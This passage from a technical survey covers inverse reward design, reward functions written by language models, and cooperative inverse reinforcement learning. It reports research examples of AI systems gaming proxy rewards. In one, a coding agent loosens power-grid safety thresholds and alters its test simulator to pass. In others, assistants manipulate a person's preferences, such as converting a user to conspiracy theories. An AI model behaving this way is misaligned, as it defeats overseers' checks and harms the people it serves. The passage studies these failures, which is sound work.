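The true reward function has to be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their method would probably fail if the robot described terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour. Suppose red bricks and yellow sand are both harmless, with a reward of 0, and lava is orange. Orange is halfway between red and yellow, so any linear reward function that gives red and yellow a reward of 0 must give orange the same. Once the robot has learned that bricks and sand are harmless, every remaining candidate gives lava a reward of 0. Planning for the worst case doesn't help,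 because the real worst case isn't among the candidates. As with the cat on Ana's carpet, the robot needs a new feature, and more proxies of the same kind won't provide one.

Designers also make systematic mistakes. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that her robot's wheels damage grass, so the proxies she writes for five gardens like the first one all keep the robot off the grass. Each proxy favours a penalty of 3 over the true penalty of 0 by 3.4 to 1. If the robot treats the proxies as independent evidence, the combined odds are about 480 to 1. But all five come from the same false belief, so together they should count as little more evidence than one proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their simple error model leaves out such systematic errors.

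The robot also has to know what the designer tested. Suppose it finds a map with a lava shortcut in Alice's files and assumes that she tested her proxy there, although she never opened the file. Her proxy gives lava a weight of 0, so a robot following it would have taken the shortcut. If she could have written a weight of −10, 0 or +10, the probability that lava is harmful falls from one third to about 1 in 2,900 at β = 1, and the robot wrongly concludes that she approved of driving through lava. If the robot instead doesn't know about a test she did carry out, it will avoid things she has already found to be safe.

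Even when all the assumptions are right, a robot that plans for the worst case may be too cautious to be useful. Almost any new place contains something absent from training. If the robot treats every unfamiliar carpet or plant like lava, it will take long detours or stay where it is. A narrower prior reduces this problem, but the robot would need another source of information to learn that most plants are harmless.

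### Reward functions written by language models

Language models now write many of the reward functions for simulated robots. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a robot on each, keeps the best function, and gives the model statistics about the results so it can write improved versions.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, start from Singh's reward design problem but replace the true reward function with a written instruction and a score for how well the robot follows it. They instructed a humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward function, the robot threw the package to the target. In their own system, a vision-language model reviews videos of the trained robot,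 scores each part of the task and revises the reward code. In one case, the model detected that the robot was pushing with its torso and changed the reward function so that progress counted only when both hands touched the package.

On four humanoid tasks, this system scored 0.70 out of 1 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for reward functions written by people. Its success rate was 0.42, slightly lower than Eureka's. On 12 simpler tasks with a robot arm, the two systems were closer, with this one scoring 0.95 for following instructions and Eureka 0.87. Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores, so they depend on how well it judges the videos.

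Reward functions that a language model writes in one attempt are often unreliable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested them on grid puzzles in which the only built-in reward comes at the end. In one case, the model gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and collect it. Here is how often agents succeeded on two of the puzzles:

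| | No added reward | Written in one attempt | Revised after test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Cross a room with a gap in the lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |

The revised versions were also written with better instructions, which included a list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues gave the same advice for the one-attempt versions and compared the two methods using three language models on two puzzles. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so much of the improvement may have come from the advice rather than the revisions.

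In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for several reward functions. They measure the uncertainty of each component, such as a penalty for falling over, by how many of the functions contain it. A component in nearly all of them has low uncertainty. This lets their system skip redundant candidates and put more effort into unusual ones. Across 35 tasks, it needed 52.4% as many simulations as Eureka to reach its best performance.

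These systems look for a better proxy and then train the robot on it as if it were the true reward function, so none of them uses inverse reward design. Watching videos can show the robot throwing a package, but not how it would respond to lava if the simulation has none. Yang's measure of uncertainty doesn't help either, because if every version of the code leaves out lava, there is no disagreement to measure.

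One could apply inverse reward design to reward functions written by a language model, treating the model as the designer. But Wang and colleagues found that the same kinds of mistake recurred, such as rewarding every step or misunderstanding how the environment works. Ten reward functions from one model would therefore be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

### Proxies in more capable agents

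A more capable agent is better at finding behaviour that scores highly on the proxy, including behaviour that the designer never considered. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, protect against this by planning for the worst case, as in Lavaland, but without inferring a posterior from what the designer tested. They start from a *reference policy* whose behaviour is acceptable, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations it visits. The agent then plans for the worst reward function with that correlation to the proxy.

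They proved that a new policy improves on the reference policy's true reward by at least

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

G is the new policy's average proxy reward, and D measures how far its visits to states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. Both the proxy and true rewards are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. With r = 0.6 and G = 1, the guaranteed improvement in true reward is positive only if D is below about 1.56. A higher proxy score therefore doesn't guarantee a higher true reward if the agent has to behave very differently from the reference policy to get it.

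If the reference policy never goes near lava, the correlation places no limit on how bad lava could be, so in theory the agent should avoid it. Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks, including simulated traffic control, insulin dosing and the training of a language model. In the worst case, it performed better than an earlier method that also kept the agent close to a reference policy. Considering every correlated reward function can make the agent too cautious, so they also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features it left out. The user also has to choose r, which is hard to estimate without knowing the true reward.

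Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that no proxy of practical size is safe if a sufficiently capable agent simply maximises it. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could penalise this once she thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

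They prove a lower limit on how much information about the true reward function a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1 / p) × KL(V, B)

V is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. B is slightly above the average true reward that the agent would earn by pursuing a reward function unrelated to what anyone wants. KL(V, B) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V and B. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p is small, the agent can't count on achieving any one safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many.

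The size of this limit depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With V = 0.5, B = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical digital photograph. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be far larger in practice. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward, and they argue that the limit would still be very high.

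The theorem seems to apply to some uses of inverse reward design, although it doesn't involve the method itself. If a robot computes a cautious reward function once from Alice's proxy and then maximises it, it is still maximising a fixed objective that contains no more information about her true reward function than the proxy did. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capabilities, for example by keeping its policy close to a safe one. They prove that, under suitable conditions, an agent with the right limits can do better than one that has no information about the designer's wishes, even if its proxy contains very little. They also suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants while it acts, by getting feedback from her and asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

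## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the human and the assistant as partners

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) identifies two faults in learning what people want by passively watching them. One is that the robot may learn to seek coffee for itself unless its goal is to earn reward for Ana.

The other fault is that efficient behaviour often teaches poorly. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that Ana makes coffee as well as she can, as if the robot weren't there, so it can't account for her teaching the robot or for the robot taking part. If she wanted the robot to learn the job, she would explain the steps, show it where she keeps the spare coffee, and warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask what a button does, or make an undrinkable first cup with her guidance.

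### The game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, treats teaching, learning and helping as parts of one game for two players. It was the original assistance game, and it has these components:

| Component | Meaning | In Ana's house |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states, which both players see | Where Ana and the robot are, and who has a cup |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions of the human and of the robot | Steps through the hall or over the carpet |
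| T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) | The probability of each next state, given both actions | The chance of a spill |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters, of which only the human knows the true one | How much Ana might mind stains |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players | Minus 1 for each step and θ for each stain |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The prior over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know | How common each θ is |
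| γ | The discount factor | 1 |

The game starts with a random draw of s₀ and θ from the prior. Only Ana observes θ. At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions. Both then earn the reward R and see what the other did, and the transition function determines the next state. The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

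The rules don't mention teaching or learning. Ana teaches and the robot learns whenever this increases the reward they share.

Suppose Ana carries one cup to her study while the robot watches, and the robot then carries ten. Under the prior, θ is equally likely to be 20 or 150. The robot has the steadier grip, so it should cross the carpet if θ is 20 (for −3.4 instead of −5) and use the hall if θ is 150 (for −5 instead of −6). The hall is better for Ana in both cases, so the robot learns nothing if she takes the best route for herself. It then does best to plan with the average θ of 85, which makes the carpet worth −4.7, so it crosses the carpet all ten times.

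They would do better if Ana used her route as a signal, crossing the carpet if θ is 20 and taking the hall if it is 150. The robot could then simply follow her lead:

| | Total reward if θ is 20 | Total reward if θ is 150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always takes the hall, and the robot always takes the carpet | −39 | −65 | −52 |
| Ana signals with her route, and the robot takes the same one | −41 | −55 | −48 |

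In both rows, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Only the second row is the *optimal policy pair*, the two policies that together earn the most on average. Signalling lowers the total by 2 when θ is 20 and raises it only when θ is 150. Ana and the robot therefore have to agree on the signal before she knows θ.

Without such an agreement, the robot can misread Ana's route. If θ is 20 and Ana doesn't know that her route is meant as a signal, she takes the hall. A robot that expects a signal concludes that θ is 150 and takes the hall ten times, for a total of −55 instead of −39. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both players, and leave open how two independent players would arrive at a good pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi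 and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as the lack of a common language. Each action both earns reward and carries information, and the players have to learn what each other's actions mean as they play. The paper gives learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game in which the assistant does see its reward.

### Reducing the game to one decision-maker

In an optimal policy pair, each player takes into account what the other knows. Finding such a pair is NEXP-complete in general, and algorithms for it can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it is easier in CIRL, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

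The proof replaces the two players with a single coordinator, who sees what both of them see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Ana a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "carpet if θ is 20, hall if θ is 150". Ana applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from what she does.

The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, each a pair of a world state and a reward parameter. For every policy pair in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward.

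In a POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the current belief. The coordinator can see the world state, so it is uncertain only about θ. The robot has seen the same events and can compute the same belief. Some optimal policy pair therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot doesn't have to remember Ana's earlier actions, provided that it updated its belief correctly after each one.

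To play her half of this pair, Ana needs to know what the robot believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that either player can compute the robot's belief, because both know the prior. The calculation depends on Ana's whole policy as well as the action she takes. Her walk through the hall proves that θ is 150 if she would have crossed the carpet for any other value of θ, but it is no evidence if she would have taken the hall whatever θ was.

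The reduced problem can still be hard to solve. With two routes and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 1,024 rules for Ana at every step. Researchers have since found faster algorithms.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to determine whether it is best for the human to act as an expert would and leave the inference to the robot. In the *learning phase*, the human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone in the *deployment phase*, where it can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1.

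In the deployment phase, the robot will get no more information, so it should maximise the reward for the mean θ in its belief. This extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about planning with the average reward function.

The robot's beliefs depend on how it expects the human to behave. Suppose it expects an *expert demonstration*, in which she picks whatever earns the most reward in the learning phase. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. An expert therefore makes two staples if θ is below ½ and two paperclips if it is above ½, and might make one of each only if θ is exactly ½.

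| The human makes | The robot's belief about θ | Mean θ | 90 staples are worth | 50 of each are worth | 90 paperclips are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | Uniform from 0 to ½ | ¼ | 67.5 | 50 | 22.5 |
| One of each | Exactly ½ | ½ | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | Uniform from ½ to 1 | ¾ | 22.5 | 50 | 67.5 |

The robot therefore makes 90 of whichever item the human made two of, and 50 of each if she made one of each. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which is the robot's best response to an expert demonstrator.

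Now let the human take the robot's response into account. Over both phases, her options are worth:

two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

Making one of each is better than making two staples if 92(1 − θ) < 51, so θ must be above 41/92, or about 0.446. It is better than making two paperclips if 92θ < 51, so θ must be below 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each, although an expert would almost never do so.

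At θ = 0.49, for example, making two staples leads to a total of 46.92, and making one of each leads to 51. Making one of each loses her 0.02 in the learning phase, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

So even when the robot expects an expert demonstration, giving one is not the human's best response. If the robot finds out how she actually chooses, it has no reason to change its policy, because choosing one of each now means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and the mean is still ½. The two policies are best responses to each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify them as the optimal equilibrium of the game.

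The gain is small here because the human changes her choice for only 11% of the values of θ. Averaged over all values, the total reward rises from 69 to 69.27. Even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28, so her teaching achieves nearly all the gain possible from knowing θ.

### Demonstrations that teach

The paperclip game is small enough to solve exactly. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived an approximate rule for choosing an *instructive demonstration*. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the robot infers the weights by matching feature counts:

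choose τ to maximise θ · φ(τ) − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the vector of feature counts for the demonstration τ, and φ_θ is the average feature counts the robot would expect from someone with reward parameters θ. The first term is the reward the human earns while demonstrating. The second penalizes her for feature counts that differ from those the robot would expect given her true θ, and η sets the size of the penalty.

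Suppose each step in one corner of a room is worth 1 and each step in another corner is worth 0.8. The demonstration lasts ten steps, not counting the walk between the corners. An expert stays in the first corner and earns 10, so the robot may conclude that the second is worthless. If the robot's noise model predicts six steps in the first corner and four in the second for someone with these rewards, then staying in the first corner has a squared distance of 4² + 4² = 32 from the prediction. With a penalty weight of η = 0.1, it scores 10 − 3.2 = 6.8. Spending six steps in the first corner and four in the second earns only 9.2 but has no penalty, so it is the better demonstration.

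The researchers tested the rule on a simulated grid. A program playing the human steered from the centre of the map for the first half of the time, then the robot, which used maximum-entropy inference, took over from a random position. The experiment compared instructive and expert demonstrations of the same random reward functions, 500 with 3 features and 500 with 10.

Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret in both settings. They also gave more accurate estimates of the reward function and of the behaviour it implies. The advantage on these two measures was larger with 3 features, probably because there was less to teach. The expert typically went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator visited several good ones.

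A second experiment varied β, the rationality that the robot assumed in the human. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. At β = 0, the robot expects random movement whatever θ is, so it cannot learn anything from a demonstration. At a very high β, it expects her to take only the best path. Many reward functions have the same best path, so she cannot show the robot which one is hers. A robot that expects some mistakes also expects her to spend some time in the second-best corner, and she can use that time to show how good that corner is.

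In these experiments the human does all the teaching, but a robot can also make her behaviour more informative. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a robot that commits to a policy before the human chooses hers. In one example, a person walks through a maze to a target that the robot doesn't know, and the robot decides which doors to unlock. Each robot policy gives her a different maze, and the robot learns from how she adapts to each. In experiments on mazes and random MDPs, the robot estimated the reward function much better than it could have from demonstrations in one fixed environment.

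Ana's robot could do the same by shutting a door so that the hall route takes nine steps instead of five. If Ana knows this before she sets out, she will cross the carpet if θ is 20 and take the hall if it is 150, just because each is the better route for her. The average total is then −50, which is better than −52 but worse than the −48 they get when she signals, because the detour wastes steps. However, they don't have to agree on a signal first.

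### How people teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would give instructive demonstrations rather than expert ones. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people behave differently when they are teaching. They modelled a teacher as someone who picks a trajectory according to what an observer would infer from it:

P(teacher shows τ | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | τ)^α

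The observer in this formula assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational and isn't teaching, and α measures how carefully the teacher chooses. Ho and colleagues compare this to teaching someone what an even number is. The examples 2, 2 and 2 are all correct, but 2, 18 and 202 are much more helpful.

In the first experiment, 60 people moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Half were only told which goal earned a reward. The second group had to show it to a partner, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but people in the second group still tended to take a path that ruled out the other goals early. They did so on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

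The second experiment, with another 60 people, used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing someone else how to do it made detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to already visited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching, inferred the tiles' rewards more accurately from the people who were showing the task.

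However, people are not always good teachers, and what makes a good lesson depends on the learner. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) studied robot arms that imitate demonstrations directly, without inferring a reward. In simulation, every demonstration completed the task, but varying the path, grip angle or timing lowered the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. This robot learned better from consistent demonstrations, so the detours that helped in the tile experiment could have made it worse.

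Sun and colleagues then trained ten novices with a headset that displayed the path, grip and speed to aim for. Ten others practised for as long without this guidance. Everyone then recorded new demonstrations with the guidance switched off. On block-lifting tasks, the average success rate was 63 percentage points higher for robots that learned from the trained group. Two months later, with no further training, the advantage still averaged 39 points for lifting five kinds of fruit. People can therefore learn to teach a particular robot, but ordinary practice was much less effective than guidance based on what that robot learns well from.

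### When the robot expects a lesson and gets none

Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that interpreting people's behaviour as teaching can backfire for a robot, even if people do teach. A *literal* human just acts to earn reward, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A *pedagogic* human picks actions to inform a literal robot, and a *pragmatic* robot assumes that she is pedagogic.

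In their example, the robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic one always walks on the grass to make the point. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third, while a pragmatic robot lowers it to zero. The average squared error in this probability, over both possible rules and everything she might do, is:

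| Robot | Human | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs rank in this order, apart from possible ties, in any game where the two players share a payoff. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. It is therefore safer for a robot to mistake a pedagogic human for a literal one than to mistake a literal human for a pedagogic one.

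They also ran both robots on the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment. As expected, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were showing it. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were showing the task, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

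One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so as the model predicts. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70.0% were pedagogic, the pragmatic robot still inferred the right reward function 90% of the time, more often than the literal robot did. Real people must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too, and the literal robot performed better despite these departures.

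A more accurate model of the teacher doesn't necessarily help a robot infer rewards. The researchers gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted people's actions much better, but its inferences did not improve. They also constructed a case with two possible rewards and nine observations in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another, yet gives the true rewards a lower probability. This happens because the better predictor is accurate on the actions that are easy to interpret but poor on the ambiguous one. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach, though others have continued to develop pragmatic robots.

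### What the game takes for granted

Ana can tailor a demonstration to the robot's belief only if she knows that belief, so the game assumes a shared prior. Suppose θ is 20, and she thinks the robot considers 20 and 150 equally likely. She expects it to cross the carpet, so she sees no reason to demonstrate anything. If the robot instead starts out 90% sure that θ is 150, it will take the hall on all ten trips and lose 1.6 units on each. The prior also has to include her true reward function, so the game doesn't help if her reward depends on something the robot has never considered, such as a cat.

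In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, both players also see the whole state of the world, so the model doesn't cover situations where, for example, only the robot can see a bicycle. If the players see different things, their actions may have to convey facts as well as preferences.

The game has only one human. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that it is no longer fully cooperative with several. The robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, but each person cares about their own and may gain by misleading it. Suppose Ana wants the robot to average 0.4 carpet steps per trip, her son wants 1.6, and the robot matches the average of their demonstrations. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot averages 1.0. If Ana avoids the carpet entirely while the robot is watching, the average falls to 0.8, closer to what she wants.

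A theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 shows that an incentive to misrepresent preferences is hard to avoid. If nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting what they want, the method must be a lottery over rules that either allow only two possible outcomes or let one person decide. Working out how to mislead is not too hard either, because Fickinger and colleagues found a fast algorithm that computes the most effective misleading demonstration.

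Their remedy is to have the robot learn from work that matters to the people doing it. Ana has to walk the long way round to pretend that she hates the carpet, and she is less likely to do so if she makes many such trips herself. Fickinger and colleagues proved that honesty is always the best strategy if people care enough about the reward from their own work, compared with what the robot will do later. A smaller stake still makes cheating less often worthwhile. When three people vote on three options, one third of the possible preferences give a voter a reason to cheat if only the result matters, compared with one ninth if the voter's own choice matters as much as the result.

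### Preferences that change

CIRL draws θ once, at the start, and never changes it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow a different θ in every round, but require the whole sequence to be fixed before the game begins. They proved that without this condition the players can keep falling short of the best fixed pair of policies for ever. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the assistant scores a point if it names the right preference. In hindsight, some fixed pair of policies would have been right at least two thirds of the time, by giving a signal to each of the two most common preferences. But after seeing a given signal, the assistant can name at most one preference with a probability above one half, so in every round there is a preference that the players will convey at most half the time. An opponent who has watched them play can pick such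 a preference every round. The players then fall behind the fixed pair by at least one point every six rounds on average, however long they practise. This is a worst case, because real preferences don't change in whatever way is hardest for the assistant.

A more realistic worry is that the assistant changes what people want. Suppose θ is 150 and Ana would permanently stop caring about the carpet after one bad stain. If the robot stains it on the first morning, that trip is worth −153 instead of −5. Each later trip across the carpet is worth −3 instead of −5, so the robot makes up the loss after 74 more trips. A robot that maximises her total reward, judging each trip by her preferences at the time, will therefore stain the carpet on purpose if it plans far enough ahead.

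Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a *dynamic reward MDP*, in which the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the state:

T(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) = the probability that action a leads from state s and preferences θ to s′ and θ′

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure has a reward of 100. The total over three steps is 100, so a system that maximises the sum of his rewards, each judged by his preferences at the time, will convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

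Counting only the preferences that Bob has at the start would prevent this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the system will keep him one even if he begins to have doubts. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

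Making θ part of the state lets the assistant predict these changes but doesn't settle whose judgement counts, Bob's before or Bob's after. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers:

| What the assistant maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward by the person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Reward by their final preferences | Earlier objections to being influenced count for nothing |
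| Reward by their initial preferences | They can't change their mind, or they get something they come to hate |
| Reward by the preferences they would have had without the assistant | The assistant can't help them develop better ones, and may still influence them |
| Reward at each moment, without altering how their preferences develop | Often the assistant can do nothing at all |
| Reward for the next step only | Tricks that work at once, such as clickbait, still pay, and the assistant can't plan |
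| Reward by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences they could have | Often the assistant can do nothing at all |

The last rule allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, or at least not mind. Bob's two selves want opposite things, so no influence qualifies and the system is not allowed to show him anything. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of optimal behaviour will work in every case. They take some comfort in how people manage to help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it.

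## Computing what a cooperative assistant should do

The reduction to a single coordinator turns an assistance game into an ordinary POMDP, but usually one far too large to solve. If the human has 4 actions and θ has 10 possible values, the coordinator must choose at every step among 4¹⁰ (about a million) rules that assign her an action for each value of θ, and it can pair each rule with any of the robot's actions.

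Faster methods predict what the human will do instead of choosing a rule for her to follow, so the accuracy of the prediction limits how good their results can be.

### Letting the human choose for herself

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues pointed out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the coordinator can ignore nearly all of these rules. The human knows θ, so if she also knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions, she can work out which action is best. The robot can do the same calculation for every θ she might have.

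Their method works backwards from the end of the game. A plan σ for the robot consists of an action aᴿ to take now and, for each action aᴴ the human might take, a further plan v(aᴴ) to follow afterwards. The value of the plan in state s, if the human has reward parameter θ, is

V(σ, s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × V(v(aᴴ), s′, θ)

The maximum is over the human's actions and the sum is over the next states. With 10 values of θ and 4 actions, the robot now compares four actions ten times for each plan, once for each value of θ, instead of considering a million rules. It then picks the plan with the highest average value under its belief.

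In the earlier game, Ana carries one cup while the robot watches, and the robot then carries ten. θ is equally likely to be 20 or 150. If the robot uses the same route for all ten trips, it has four possible plans:

| The robot's plan | Ana's best route and the total if θ is 20 | Ana's best route and the total if θ is 150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the carpet | Hall, −39 | Hall, −65 | −52 |
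| Always the hall | Hall, −55 | Hall, −55 | −55 |
| The same route as Ana | Carpet, −41 | Hall, −55 | −48 |
| The opposite route to Ana | Hall, −39 | Hall, −65 | −52 |

The calculation produces the signalling solution without a separate instruction to teach or to look for signals. Ana still has to know the robot's plan, or she will take the hall out of habit.

Malik and colleagues proved that the method finds an optimal policy and divides the time and memory needed for each step of the calculation by the number of rules. They tested it on a game in which a human and a robot prepare a meal together and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs took less than half a second with up to six recipes. Adding ingredients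 slowed their method more than adding recipes did, because the robot needs a follow-up plan for every action the human could take. With three ingredients, their method took five seconds, and the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

They also added the new update to approximate methods that sample possible futures. With four recipes and four ingredients, one such method averaged 0.63 out of a possible 1, up from 0.43 with the standard update. One of the games they solved had about 10 billion states.

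In the solutions to these games, even waiting can be a signal. Suppose a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, while tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with the meat. If the human wants soup, she adds a tomato. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, because bread could also be for soup. The robot infers that she wants a sandwich, since she would have added a tomato if she wanted soup. With these policies, the human and robot always made the right dish. When the human chose as if she were cooking alone and the robot interpreted her actions that way, they failed up to half the time.

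The same update works for a human who makes mistakes. The maximum becomes an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one:

V(σ, s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × Σ π(aᴴ | Q) × Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × V(v(aᴴ), s′, θ)

Here Q contains the values of her actions given the robot's plan, and π can be the Boltzmann model or any other rule that depends on those values. If Ana's β is only 0.1, the plan to follow her route is worth −49.8 instead of −48 but is still the best of the four.

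Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong. With four recipes, a human who took the robot's inferences into account got the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if she chose noisily. A human who acted as if she were alone got it about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she wasn't. The robot therefore coped much better with a human who taught noisily than with one who didn't teach at all. A very preliminary pilot study with real people found some signs that they teach in this game.

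### One round of reasoning about each other

Even with the new update, planning over beliefs is usually too slow for a robot to do while someone waits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games in which the robot can instead reason through a short chain of imagined players. These players are H0, R1, H2 and R3, where H stands for human and R for robot.

In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, and it doesn't matter who places which. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The person goes first. Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape.

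H0 builds as if she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she puts her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, both positions are equally good, so she picks one at random.

R1 assumes that the person is H0, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. If she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

R1 can't become surer than this in one step, even if it assumes that she never makes mistakes. The researchers call this limit an *inference ceiling*. If b is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.4, so R1 still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, R1 is certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. They end up with the tall shape either way, so a person who wants the wide one can't get it. The same happens whenever b is below one third.

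H2 is a person who predicts how R1 will respond to each of her actions. Suppose R1 itself is noisy, with β = 1. When b is 0.25, R1 puts its block at the side with probability 0.40 if hers is at the side, and with probability 0.88 if hers is on top. Her average reward is then:

| | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| She wants the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

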